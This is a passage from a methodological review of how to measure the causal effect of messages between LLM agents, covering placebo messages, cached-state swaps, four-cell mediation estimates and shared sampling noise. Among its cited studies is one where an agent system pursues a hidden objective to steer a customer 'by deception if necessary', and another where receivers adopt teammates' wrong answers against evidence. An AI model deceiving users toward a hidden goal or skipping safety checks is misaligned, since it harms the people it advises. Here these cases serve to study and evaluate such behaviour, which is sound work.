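The researchers next kept the evidence fixed and had another model rewrite each message to reach the opposite conclusion. The rewriting corrected wrong conclusions and corrupted right ones. Accuracy with the evidence available was:

| | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, sender right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| HotpotQA, sender wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
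| MuSiQue, sender right | 68.2% | 90.3% | 50.9% |
| MuSiQue, sender wrong | 11.0% | 8.0% | 50.2% |

MuSiQue is another benchmark of questions that combine several facts. Accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations tested. The message effects are large, but the rewriting changed more than the conclusion. On average, the old and new messages shared only 60% to 73% of their words, and the model that rewrote them was not the original sender.

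Gong and colleagues therefore also made minimal edits, changing only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. They used correct messages and items that the receiver could answer alone. On MuSiQue, the edit made GPT-4o mini wrong on 12 of 48 items, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 13 of 51 and Kimi K2.6 on 3 of 49. On HotpotQA, the figures were 9 of 81, 10 of 80 and 2 of 83. On database queries, the edit changed the outcome in only one of 113 cases.

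The stated conclusion thus affects some receivers by itself. The minimal edits probably understate this effect, because the edited message still contains reasoning that points to the right answer. A sender would seldom write such a message, and a careful receiver could spot the contradiction. Li and colleagues' study of medical exam questions also suggests that reasoning makes a conclusion more persuasive. When their small model read the sender's full reasoning as well as its answer, the number of responses matching the sender's rose from 45 to 93 where the sender was right, and from 23 to 67 where it was wrong. They caution that a match doesn't prove that the receiver adopted the sender's answer.

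Editing a message's conclusion may not reliably predict the effect of changing the sender, because reasoning can help even when the conclusion is wrong. On MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6 was right less often as a sender than GPT-4o mini (45.6% vs. 56.2%). Multiplying this difference by the effect of reversing a conclusion, about 40 points, predicts that Kimi's messages would raise accuracy by about 4 points less than GPT-4o mini's, but they raised it by 20.4 points, compared with 7.7 for GPT-4o mini's. Kimi wrote about four times as much reasoning. Its messages with wrong conclusions helped on 22 items, and in 86% of these the right answer appeared somewhere in the reasoning.

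#### Other explanations

GPT-4o mini did not seem to defer to messages because they came from a teammate. Gong and colleagues gave it the same wrong messages as a teammate's draft, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source. Of 64 HotpotQA items that it had answered correctly alone, it got 17, 16 and 18 wrong, respectively. It got 16 wrong when the prompt named a teammate but also said that the evidence took precedence. Without a message it got only one wrong, so random variation between runs explains very few of these errors. This also makes it unlikely that the sender and receiver made the same mistakes independently because of shared training.

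*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates a message's content from its source more finely in replayed games. Some conditions present an agent's own text as its partner's, or the partner's text as the agent's own.

The order of the inputs might also matter, since a receiver could give too much weight to whatever it reads first. In another experiment, the receiver answered from the evidence before it saw the message. Wrong messages still did harm, and right ones still helped. A third experiment checked whether a second look at the question was enough to change answers, by putting receivers with and without the message through the same two-step review. On HotpotQA items where the sender was wrong, GPT-4o mini was right only without the message 34 times and right only with it 5 times. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the counts were 9 and 0. For Kimi K2.6 they were 4 and 0,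 too few to rule out chance.

Asking receivers to reason step by step did not reliably prevent overrides. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to say which of two directors was from the United States. It quoted evidence that one was born in Connecticut and the other in Hong Kong, said that the teammate "oddly picks" the one born in Hong Kong, and then chose him too "for consistency".

These experiments provide strong evidence that the content of a message can change what a receiver does. They don't estimate an indirect effect, because none of them changes the sender's input. To measure how much of a misleading document's effect passes through the message, for example, we would also have to give the document to the sender and see how the sender's drafts change. The size of a message effect also depends on what replaces the original message, whether a placeholder, as in this study, or one of the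 alternatives that Zhang and Emu compare.

### Comparing two architectures

One might try to measure direct and indirect effects by comparing a system without messages to one with them. Li (2026) made such a comparison in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, but states that it is not a statistical mediation analysis. A fictional customer asked for help choosing between two options, and the system had a hidden objective to promote one of them, by deception if necessary.

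In the direct condition, a single model call received both the customer's request and the objective. In the mediated condition, one agent turned the objective into an emotional state and a motivation, and a second rewrote the motivation to remove deception and pressure. A third agent then advised the customer. It received the request, the emotional state and the rewritten motivation, but not the objective. In one recorded case, the second agent removed a plan to play down a language course's drawbacks but kept the aim of recommending that course.

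The experiment used 25 decisions, made each option the target in turn, and collected 250 replies per condition:

| | Recommended the target | Recommended the other option | No clear choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.8% | 30.4% | 54.8% | −0.156 |
| Mediated | 26.0% | 6.4% | 67.6% | 0.196 |

The score is the share of replies that favour the target minus the share that favour the other option. The difference of 0.352 arose mostly because fewer replies recommended against the target. The coders may have known which condition each reply came from, but the two initial rounds of coding agreed on 93% of replies and both gave a difference in the same direction.

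Each score is the total effect of the objective's direction in a different system, so the two are not a natural direct effect and a natural indirect effect. The last agent in the mediated system never sees the objective, so the objective has no direct effect by design and the whole 0.196 passes through messages. The whole −0.156 is direct because the direct system has no message. Their sum, 0.04, is not the total effect in either system.

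Li also points out that the two conditions differ in prompts, number of calls, context and amount of computation. The single call received instructions to fabricate drawbacks and create false urgency, while the last agent in the chain received much milder text. The model may have reacted against the harsher wording, or the extra calls may have made the difference, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

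The hosting company would make the same mistake if it compared its pipeline with a single agent that reads the ticket and restores the database itself. Suppose urgency raises that agent's rate of unchecked restores by 35 points. The executor's pure direct effect is 12 points, so using 35 in its place would be wrong. Adding 35 to the 28 points that pass through the planner gives 63, more than the pipeline's total effect of 54.

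To estimate both effects in Li's setting, an experimenter would need to give the last agent the objective as well as the messages, in a prompt with the same layout every time. The experimenter could then run all four combinations, with the first and last agents' objectives favouring either the same option or different ones.

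## What should the message be replaced with?

Deleting the planner's message, sending a meaningless one and sending one about a different ticket all deprive the executor of the planner's advice, but they can give very different estimates of the message's effect. Take urgent tickets about the larger database. When the executor reads the planner's own messages, it skips the check on 63% of these tickets. Suppose that other *replacement messages* give these rates:

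| What the executor reads | Unchecked restores | Difference from 63% | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 35% | 28 points | the presence of a message |
| Placebo | 40% | 23 points | content, as opposed to format and length |
| Another ticket's message | 42% | 21 points | content specific to this ticket |
| Planner's message with the recommendation reversed | 27% | 36 points | one claim |
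| A message the executor writes itself | 57% | 6 points | having a separate planner |

A *placebo message*, such as "ticket received and logged", has the original's format and length but no useful content. The harness can instead use another ticket's message, drawn from an equal mix of routine and urgent tickets about the same kind of database. The executor then receives "run now" 45% of the time, so it skips the check with probability $0.55 \times 0.15 + 0.45 \times 0.75 = 0.42$. The executor can also write its own message by reading its header and drafting a recommendation, using as much computation as the planner. We suppose it writes "run now" 70% of the time.

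None of these differences is the indirect effect of urgency, which we would measure by delivering the message the planner writes when the same ticket has a routine header. That message lowers the rate to 21%.

Some of the differences add up:

$$
\begin{aligned}
63-35 &= (42-35)+(63-42) = 7+21\\
63-42 &= (57-42)+(63-57) = 15+6
\end{aligned}
$$

The planner's message adds 28 points compared with silence. A message about another ticket would add 7 of those points, and the other 21 depend on the message being about this ticket. The executor could have supplied 15 of those 21 points itself, so it needed a planner for only 6.

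### Silence and placebos

Deleting the message is the simplest option, but if an agent reconsiders its answer only when a message arrives, deletion also removes the chance to reconsider. Li and colleagues, using medical exam questions and three other benchmarks, let the receiver revise its first answer whether or not a message arrived. Without a message, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, still corrected 7% to 14% of its wrong answers in cases where the sender was right. Comparing revised answers with first answers would have credited the messages with these corrections.

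A placebo keeps the message's place in the prompt filled, so the comparison leaves out the effects of format and length. But a placebo may have effects of its own. The researchers behind *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* had pairs of agents play ten-round games in which each agent chose between two actions after exchanging one-sentence messages. They then replayed 38,400 recorded decisions, changing only the latest message or its label. The outcome was expected switching, the chance that an agent's actions in two successive rounds would differ if we drew each from its probabilities for that round. The table gives the reduction in switching, in percentage points, compared with no message:

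| What the agent read | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message, labelled as the partner's | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Partner's message, labelled as its own | 4.38 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Own message, labelled as its own | 4.73 | 1.59 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Unrelated text, no label | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
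| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

These conditions separate a message's content, its author and its displayed role. For Qwen, the author hardly mattered, since the agent's own words had the same effect as its partner's when they were labelled as the partner's. The displayed role mattered more, because the partner's message lost two thirds of its effect when the agent saw it labelled as its own. Content mattered most, since the real message reduced switching by 21 points more than unrelated text did when both were labelled as the partner's.

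Unrelated text with the partner's label made every model switch more, so it was not a neutral placebo. An agent might take an irrelevant reply as a sign that its partner is confused or unreliable. For Granite, the real message seems useless compared with no message, but worth 10 points compared with the labelled placebo. An evaluator who used only one of these baselines could reach either conclusion, depending on which one they chose.

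Placebos are even harder to design for agents that exchange internal states. As a language model reads, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token in every layer, and it uses them as it writes. This store is the *KV cache*. In the LatentMAS system, the sender passes its cache instead of a written message, and the harness places it in front of the receiver's own cache.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, replaced the sender's cache with zeros, with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the original values, or with the cache from another question. On medical exam questions, Qwen3-8B was right 75.2% of the time with the correct cache and 74.8% with another question's. Its accuracy was 14.7 points lower with zeros than with the correct cache, and with random numbers it got none of 2,500 answers right.

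An evaluator who replaced the message with zeros would estimate its value at 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache gives an estimate of 0.4 points (90% confidence interval −1.34 to 2.14). A cache full of zeros is unlike anything the receiver normally reads, so much of the 14.7 points may come from disrupting the receiver. Any well-formed cache may also help a little.

### Another task's message

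A message from another task is a real message in a familiar format, so it shouldn't disrupt the receiver in this way. But swapping messages between tasks tests only the content on which the two tasks differ, so the result depends on which task the replacement comes from. If the hosting company's harness took every replacement from another urgent ticket about the same kind of database, the executor would still receive "run now" 80% of the time. Its rate of unchecked restores would stay at 63%, even though it relies heavily on the planner's recommendation. If the harness always chose a ticket with the opposite recommendation, the rate would fall to 27%. The message effect could therefore be 0, 21 or 36 points, depending on how the harness chose the other ticket.

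Gazzaev and colleagues chose messages that differed in a particularly harmful way. Their agents were diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and revise it over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They tested the agents on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, each of which takes two facts to answer. Each agent received one of the facts, mixed with irrelevant ones, and one agent was always the receiver. Over 1,000 questions, its accuracy was:

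| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| For this question | 80.8% |
| For another question | 46.8% |

Gazzaev and colleagues call the difference between the last two figures, 34.0 points (95% confidence interval 30.7 to 37.2), the content effect. Compared with silence, the right message raised accuracy by only 8.2 points (5.7 to 10.7), while the wrong message lowered it by the other 25.8 points.

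Such harm was likely because the researchers took each wrong message from a question with a different answer label, and they had trained the message encoder to preserve the answer label. A label such as "C" makes sense on any multiple-choice question, so the receiver could easily adopt the wrong label from the message.

A simple model shows how this harm inflates the apparent value of the right message. Suppose the receiver alone is right with probability $a$, the sender is right with probability $s$, and the receiver adopts the message's answer on a fraction $f$ of questions, regardless of who is right. With the right message its accuracy is $fs+(1-f)a$. If the answer in another question's message is always wrong, its accuracy with that message is $(1-f)a$. The difference is

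$$fs = \underbrace{f(s-a)}_{\text{benefit of the right message}} + \underbrace{fa}_{\text{harm of the wrong one}}.$$

If both agents are right 70% of the time and the receiver adopts 40% of the answers it reads, messages do not improve its accuracy. Replacing them with wrong-question messages would still lower its accuracy from 70% to 42%, which would look like a 28-point effect of content. A wrong message can do more harm when the receiver is more accurate alone.

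The problem nearly disappears when the receiver is rarely right without a message, because a wrong message can then do little harm. On a lookup task in the same study, a smaller model was right 8.6% of the time with no message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message from another problem. The difference between the right and wrong messages was therefore nearly equal to the benefit of the right one.

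So the QASC result is strong evidence that the receiver used the content of its messages, but 34 points is a poor estimate of how much they helped. The measured benefit also depended on timing. The 80.8% came from four rounds of exchange, whereas a single exchange just before the receiver answered gave 87.8%, which is 15.2 points more than silence.

Cheng and colleagues directly measured the harm a wrong message does. Their sender read a list of four pairs of invented words, and the receiver, Qwen3-8B, had to pick which of four words went with a given one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. As a control, the sender read a list in the same format that was useless for the question. The receiver was right on all 1,500 questions with the correct cache, 24.3% of the time with the useless list and 11.1% with a cache from another question. With the other question's cache, about 64% of its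 answers matched the right answer to that other question. The apparent effect of the content was 75.7 points measured against the useless list and 88.9 points against the other question's cache, a 13-point difference caused by the wrong message.

The same word-pair test distinguished LatentMAS from two other systems. C2C uses a trained network to convert the sender's cache for a different receiving model. Its accuracy was 23% with the correct cache, about the same with another question's cache, and only 6% with zeros. A comparison with zeros alone would have suggested that C2C conveyed the sender's information. KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, did convey a little. Its accuracy was 31.6% with the correct cache and 22.6% with another question's.

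### An audit of latent channels

In July 2026, Zhang and Emu combined several replacements in one audit of LatentMAS. The receiver got no message, the message for the current problem, a message for another problem of similar length from the same benchmark, or a message it had generated itself with the same amount of computation. They report five measures. Three are versions of positive signalling, positive listening and the causal influence of communication. For signalling, they test whether the message reveals if the sender's own answer is right. For listening, they compare the receiver's output probabilities with the current message and with none, and for causal influence they compare the current message with another problem's. The remaining two measures are differences in accuracy:

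- *Content-attributable gain* (CAG) is accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with another problem's.
- The *self-substitution gap* (SSG) is accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with the self-generated one.

If $U$ is the accuracy under each setting, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{current}}-U_{\text{none}} &= (U_{\text{other}}-U_{\text{none}})+\mathrm{CAG}\\
\mathrm{CAG} &= (U_{\text{self}}-U_{\text{other}})+\mathrm{SSG}.
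\end{aligned}
$$

These are the same sums as in the hosting example. They hold exactly, whatever the mechanism, because each adds and subtracts the same accuracy. The results for the first sum, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark and model | Problems (runs) | Current vs none | Other vs none | Current vs other (CAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 (300) | −1.00 | −6.17 | 5.17 |
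| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 (120) | 1.67 | 3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 (60) | 15.00 | 8.33 | 6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 (40) | 10.00 | 8.13 | 1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 (160) | −0.63 | −2.97 | 2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 (80) | 0.00 | −1.56 | 1.56 |

GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, MATH-500 contains competition maths problems, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the confidence intervals for the estimates of −6.17 and 5.17 both exclude zero. On MATH-500, more than half of the 15-point gain also appeared when the message was about a different problem.

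The first sum doesn't explain the −6.17 points. Perhaps any foreign cache disrupts the receiver enough to lower its score by about 6 points, and the right content recovers most of that loss. Or perhaps another problem's message misleads the receiver, while the right message neither disrupts it nor helps it much. The three numbers fit both explanations. A neutral placebo would distinguish them, since it should lower the score by about 6 points if the format causes the drop and by almost nothing if the content does.

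The samples were also small. The 15-point gain on MATH-500 is a net difference of nine problems out of 60, from a single run of each. The interval for the 6.67 points of content-attributable gain runs from 0.42 to 12.50. The interval for Qwen3-8B's 1.88 points includes zero, as do its intervals on ARC-Challenge.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison between the current problem's message and another problem's, with 2,500 answers per condition. On GSM8K, the content effect was 1.52 points for Qwen3-4B (90% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.96) and 0.00 for Qwen3-8B (−0.98 to 0.98), so the earlier estimates of 5.17 and −2.29 were probably too far from zero. But the two studies used different problems, which may explain some of the gap. Cheng and colleagues could rule out a content effect as large as 2.8 points, the average gain LatentMAS's developers report, in all seven combinations of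 Qwen3 model and benchmark they tested. The receiver can solve most problems on these benchmarks without help. The same system conveyed the invented word pairs perfectly, so its messages can carry information when the receiver needs it.

Measures of listening can't replace measures of task performance. Zhang and Emu compared how much messages shifted the probabilities of the first token in the receiver's answer. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, messages sometimes shifted these probabilities a lot without improving accuracy, while on MATH-500 accuracy improved even in runs where the probabilities barely changed.

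### A message the receiver writes itself

When both agents run on the same model, the receiver might have written much the same message itself because of their shared training. The main test for this is to replace the sender's message with one the receiver wrote, which removes the other agent but keeps what the two have in common. The receiver has to use as much computation as the sender did, because models often answer better after generating more text, and a benefit of extra thinking would otherwise look like a benefit of teamwork.

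If the receiver had the sender's model, instructions and information, the message it writes to itself would be another sample from the same distribution as the sender's, and the expected difference would be zero. Anything a separate agent contributes must therefore come from its role, information or tools. The hosting company's planner reads the body of the ticket, which the executor can't see, so the 6 points in the example may reflect the ticket's contents. Giving the executor the whole ticket before it writes to itself would show whether the company needs a planner or just a better-informed executor.

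The audit's results for this comparison were mixed. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the second sum is $5.17 = 7.17 - 2.00$, and the interval for the −2.00 includes zero. The problem-specific content was useful, but the receiver could apparently produce it without help.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 6.67 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, a difference of four problems out of 60, and the interval again includes zero. For Qwen3-8B, the advantage was 10.00 points, or four problems out of 40, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Of the three comparisons, only this one clearly favours a separate agent. But the second sum then becomes $1.88 = -8.12 + 10.00$, so the receiver did about 8 points worse with its own message about the problem than with the sender's message about a different problem. We would expect the opposite if useful content explained the sender's advantage. With a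 single run on 40 problems, chance may be a better explanation.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the sender was unnecessary, either. Zhang and Emu treated an effect as negligible only if its whole interval lay within 1 point of zero, and none of the intervals for GSM8K or MATH-500 did.

The cheap-talk study provides more precise evidence, because it replayed far more decisions. Replacing the partner's message with the agent's own, under the partner's label, changed the effect by at most about 1 point on any of the four models. For this outcome, agents seem to have responded to the kind of sentence their model writes and to the label on it, whether or not a partner wrote it. But each agent had already written its own message for the game, so the researchers did not have to match any computation.

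### Part of a message

An evaluator can also remove or change only part of a message. Reversing the conclusion, as in the previous section, tests one claim. The evaluator can also send only the answer or only the reasoning.

Li and colleagues fixed every agent's first answer, then let Qwen3-4B revise its answer with no message, with only the sender's answer, or with the sender's full reasoning and answer:

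| Benchmark | Errors corrected when the sender was right: no message / answer only / full text | Right answers kept when the sender was wrong: no message / answer only / full text |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 7% / 39% / 80% | 98% / 80% / 42% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 8% / 39% / 81% | 93% / 63% / 35% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 13% / 39% / 51% | 92% / 71% / 52% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 14% / 56% / 75% | 96% / 63% / 47% |

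On every benchmark, adding the reasoning led the receiver to correct more errors but also to abandon more right answers. Li and colleagues averaged the two rates to test whether the receiver became better at telling good advice from bad. Adding the reasoning changed this average by between −3.3 and 6.6 points, and all four intervals include zero, so there is no clear evidence of improvement.

It is also unclear whether sending only the answer is better than sending the full text less often. On the medical questions, a harness could send the full text to a random third of receivers and nothing to the rest. Based on the rates in the table, receivers would keep as many right answers as they do when sent only the answer, but would correct about 31% of their errors instead of 39%. The interval for this difference includes zero, as do the intervals for the other three benchmarks.

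The effect of a message's content also depends on what the receiver is told to do with it. When Li and colleagues told the receiver to check the sender's claims in a set order before deciding, it corrected 57% of errors on the medical questions with the full text, down from 80%, and kept 67% of its right answers, up from 42%.

Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, tested messages that gave reasoning without an answer. In their invented task, several agents share a misleading passage and another has evidence for the correct answer. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, was right 89.7% of the time with the original messages, 90.1% with only their facts and reasoning, and 52.2% with only a suggested answer. Facts and reasoning lowered accuracy when they supported the shared error, whereas a suggested answer alone did not change the accuracy of receivers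 that had started out right.

A bare answer had much more influence in the study by Li and colleagues. Their receivers could work on the question themselves and might take a different answer as a sign that they had made a mistake. In the task that Meng and colleagues invented, the receiver lacked evidence that a suggested answer doesn't supply. Results about which part of a message matters may therefore not carry over to other kinds of task.

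Chun and Ahmed removed parts of messages more systematically. They masked one of their five categories of content at a time, such as reasoning or statements that nothing has changed, in five kinds of team. As a control, they masked random passages of the same length, which hardly changed accuracy on average. This is a good way to check that an effect comes from the content of the missing text and not from the gap it left.

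The effects of masking varied greatly. On maths problems, hiding the reasoning raised the reported accuracy by 18.1% in a chain of agents without assigned roles and lowered it by 18.6% in a chain with roles. Some of the reported effects are too large to have come from the masked text. In one team working on code, masking statements that nothing had changed reportedly raised accuracy by 70.4% from a baseline of 34.9%. A rise of 70.4 percentage points would put accuracy above 100%, while a relative rise of 70.4% would be about 25 points. Even the smaller rise is too large, because less than 1% of the team's responses contained such a statement and each problem involved at most nine responses. Masking could therefore have affected only about 8% of the problems, so something else must have changed between the runs.

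### Gains without content

Agents can succeed on different questions with and without messages even when the messages contain nothing useful. Researchers sometimes use such differences to justify communication, comparing the system's actual accuracy with that of an imagined oracle that picks a right answer whenever any version of the system produced one. Suppose a receiver is right on 60 of 100 questions, and a meaningless change to its prompt turns eight wrong answers right and eight right answers wrong. Its accuracy is still 60%, but an oracle choosing between the two sets of answers would score 68%.

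In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the oracle's gain arises this way. They tested three pairs of Qwen models on up to three multiple-choice benchmarks each, seven combinations in all. The helper sent either written background knowledge or its cache through C2C. For the control, the receiver saw the same question with its options in a different order, or with a message written for another question. They then resampled the control answers so that these differed from the receiver's original answers as often as the answers with real messages did.

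These inputs without answer-specific content reproduced a median of 76% of the oracle's gain over the receiver alone (95% confidence interval 68% to 89%). When the researchers also matched how many of the changed answers had originally been right or wrong, the figure was 85%. Both figures measure what a perfect chooser could gain, and no real system has one, so they don't show that content explains only a quarter or less of the messages' benefit. In the example with 100 questions, the meaningless change would produce an oracle gain of 8 points but an average gain of zero.

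Written messages did somewhat better than the control. When the researchers considered each kind of message separately, inputs without relevant content reproduced a median of 74% of the oracle's gain from text, or 84% with the stricter matching. For C2C, the figures were 113% and 120%, so the oracle typically gained less from its messages than from meaningless changes that altered as many answers. Average accuracy shows the same pattern. With the largest pair of models, the receiver answered 617 of 742 elementary science questions correctly without a message, 645 with text and 598 with C2C.

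## How are the effects estimated when agents sample their outputs?

Because agents sample their outputs, we need many runs of each version, and a measure of how far chance could have moved the result.

### The four-cell estimator

For the hosting company, the procedure is:

1. Choose the tickets in advance, along with the prompts, the tools and the rule for scoring the executor's action.
2. Run the planner several times on each ticket with a routine header and several times with an urgent one.
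3. Freeze the messages by saving them exactly as the planner wrote them.
4. Run the executor on each ticket in four cells, which combine each header with each set of messages. Before every run, restore everything else the executor reads.
5. Average the actions in each cell, separately for each ticket.
6. Subtract one cell's average from another's within each ticket, average the differences over tickets, and calculate a confidence interval that treats each ticket as one cluster.

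Let $\bar Y_i(x,x')$ be the average for ticket $i$ when the executor's header is $x$ and the planner wrote its messages under header $x'$. With $n$ tickets, the estimate of the total indirect effect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\bar Y_i(1,1)-\bar Y_i(1,0)\right].$$

We need several messages in step 2 because the planner's choice varies too. If we saved one message from a routine ticket and ran the executor on it 400 times with an urgent header, we would get about 15% or 75%, depending on which recommendation the planner happened to make. The average we want is 21%.

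For the larger database, suppose we have 400 independent runs per cell and the executor's header is urgent. It skips the check 63% of the time with messages for urgent tickets and 21% with messages for routine ones. The standard error of the 0.42 indirect effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63\times 0.37}{400}+\frac{0.21\times 0.79}{400}}\approx 0.032,$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36 to 48 points. The interaction is harder to measure because it uses all four cells. Its standard error is 0.042, and the interval around 14 points runs from about 6 to 22.

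These calculations treat every run as independent, but runs of the same ticket have a lot in common. Suppose the indirect effect varies between tickets with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 40 tickets and 10 runs of each per cell, the standard error is about 0.044. With 4 tickets and 100 runs of each per cell, the total number of runs is the same, but the standard error is about 0.10.

The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tickets at random, with replacement, and recalculates the effect each time. Zhu resampled tasks this way. One of the experiments has 240 matched blocks of runs, but they come from only 12 tasks, each repeated five times on four models. To check that no single task was responsible for the result, Zhu left out each one in turn, and an estimate of 74.2 points stayed between 72.3 and 76.4. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM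 Agents* resampled whole pairs of agents, with each pair playing ten rounds together.

Ignoring the clusters can make standard errors much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors in tests of language models. *evalci* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones when the same question is sampled repeatedly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

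Comparing cells within each ticket reduces noise by removing differences in how risky the tickets already were. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in the model's answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models on the same problems and averaging over repeated answers cut the standard error from about 4% to between 1% and 2%.

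### Average effects and single runs

The four averages are enough to estimate the natural effects. However, the company may want to know whether the executor would have run the check on one ticket if the message had been "check first". On that ticket, the header was urgent, the planner wrote "run now" and the executor ran the restore without checking.

The average rates only set limits on how often the message makes the difference in an individual run. With an urgent header, the executor skips the check 75% of the time after "run now" and 15% of the time after "check first". *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives limits which imply that the share of runs on which the executor would skip after "run now" but check after "check first" is at least $0.75-0.15=0.60$ and at most $0.75$. Dividing these limits by 0.75 gives an 80% to 100% chance that "check first" would have prevented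 a given unchecked restore that followed "run now".

To get a single number, we need an assumption about how the executor's random choices under the two messages are related. Three possibilities, all consistent with the same averages, are:

| Executor's sampling noise | Skips after either message | Skips only after "run now" | Skips only after "check first" | Checks after either message | Unchecked restores that "check first" would have prevented |
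|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 15% | 60% | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| Independent | 11.25% | 63.75% | 3.75% | 21.25% | 85% |
| Opposed | 0% | 75% | 15% | 10% | 100% |

In the first row, "run now" never makes the executor more careful. Under this condition, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the answer must be 80%. We could not determine which row is right from any number of ordinary runs. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) show the same problem for text in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Two causal models can give the same results for every intervention but differ on what a language model would have written in a particular case.

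Rerunning only the failures also misrepresents the average effect. Zhu hid the upstream message in 959 recorded cases, 218 of which had ended in a policy violation. Hiding it prevented 209 of those violations (96%) but created 31 among the other cases, for a net reduction of 178. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the message. In a smaller check, 14 of 192 prompts (7.3%) produced different actions when Zhu ran the same text three times.

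### Common random numbers

An experimenter who controls the sampler can use the same random draws in both the original and the changed run, a technique called *common random numbers*. How much this helps depends on how the sampler turns the draws into tokens.

*Gumbel-max sampling* draws a random number for each possible next token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then chosen with exactly its assigned probability. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) states that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, samples this way by default.

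Suppose the executor's action is a single token, "skip" or "check", its header is urgent, and the noise is 0.5 for "skip" and 0.2 for "check". The totals are:

| Message | Total for "skip" | Total for "check" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "run now" | $\ln 0.75+0.5=0.21$ | $\ln 0.25+0.2=-1.19$ | skip |
| "check first" | $\ln 0.15+0.5=-1.40$ | $\ln 0.85+0.2=0.04$ | check |

With this noise, the executor's action depends on the message. If the noise for "skip" were 2.5, the executor would skip the check after either message. Over many draws, the results match the "shared" row of the earlier table.

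In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) chose this sampler because it tends to keep the original token. If a model picked token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will pick A again with the same noise when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Two common settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens can break this guarantee.

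*Maximal coupling* makes the two runs agree as often as possible. If the original token had probability $p$ and now has probability $q$, the sampler keeps it with probability $\min(1,q/p)$. Otherwise it draws a new token from those whose probability has risen. An executor that skipped the check after "run now" therefore skips again after "check first" with probability $0.15/0.75=0.2$, and one that checked always checks again. The two runs agree $0.75\times0.2+0.25=40\%$ of the time. In general, they agree with probability $1-\mathrm{TV}$, where the total variation distance TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities (0.6 in this example). With only two tokens, Gumbel-max sampling gives the same 40%.

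For a self-hosted executor, the question about one ticket has a definite answer, because we can rerun the sampler with the recorded noise. It is less clear how much weight to give that answer, because it depends on the choice of sampler. Switching to a sampler that uses opposed noise would raise the share of preventable failures from 80% to 100%, even though nobody watching the system would notice a difference. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise mainly by its long use in models of human choice. The averages are a safer guide for a company deciding which agent to repair.

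### Using fewer runs

Sharing noise doesn't change the average effects, but it can reduce the number of runs we need to estimate them. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that, for scores $R$ and $R'$ from two versions of a system,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R-R')=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R-R')+2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R,R').$$

The saving is larger when the same noise tends to make both versions succeed or both fail. In the hosting example, suppose we reuse the planner's noise under the two headers and the executor's noise under the two messages. The message then changes on 70% of runs, and the executor responds on 60% of those, so the action changes on 42% of runs, always in the same direction. With 400 runs, the standard error falls from 0.032 to 0.025. About 244 runs would match the original precision.

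Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested shared noise by comparing different models on the same questions. Sharing noise cut the number of samples they needed by 40% for two models of different sizes and by up to 75% for very similar ones, but hardly helped when the models were very different. It also changed some results that depend on individual runs. When a judge compared answers in pairs, a model and its compressed version tied for first under independent noise, but under shared noise the uncompressed model ranked first alone.

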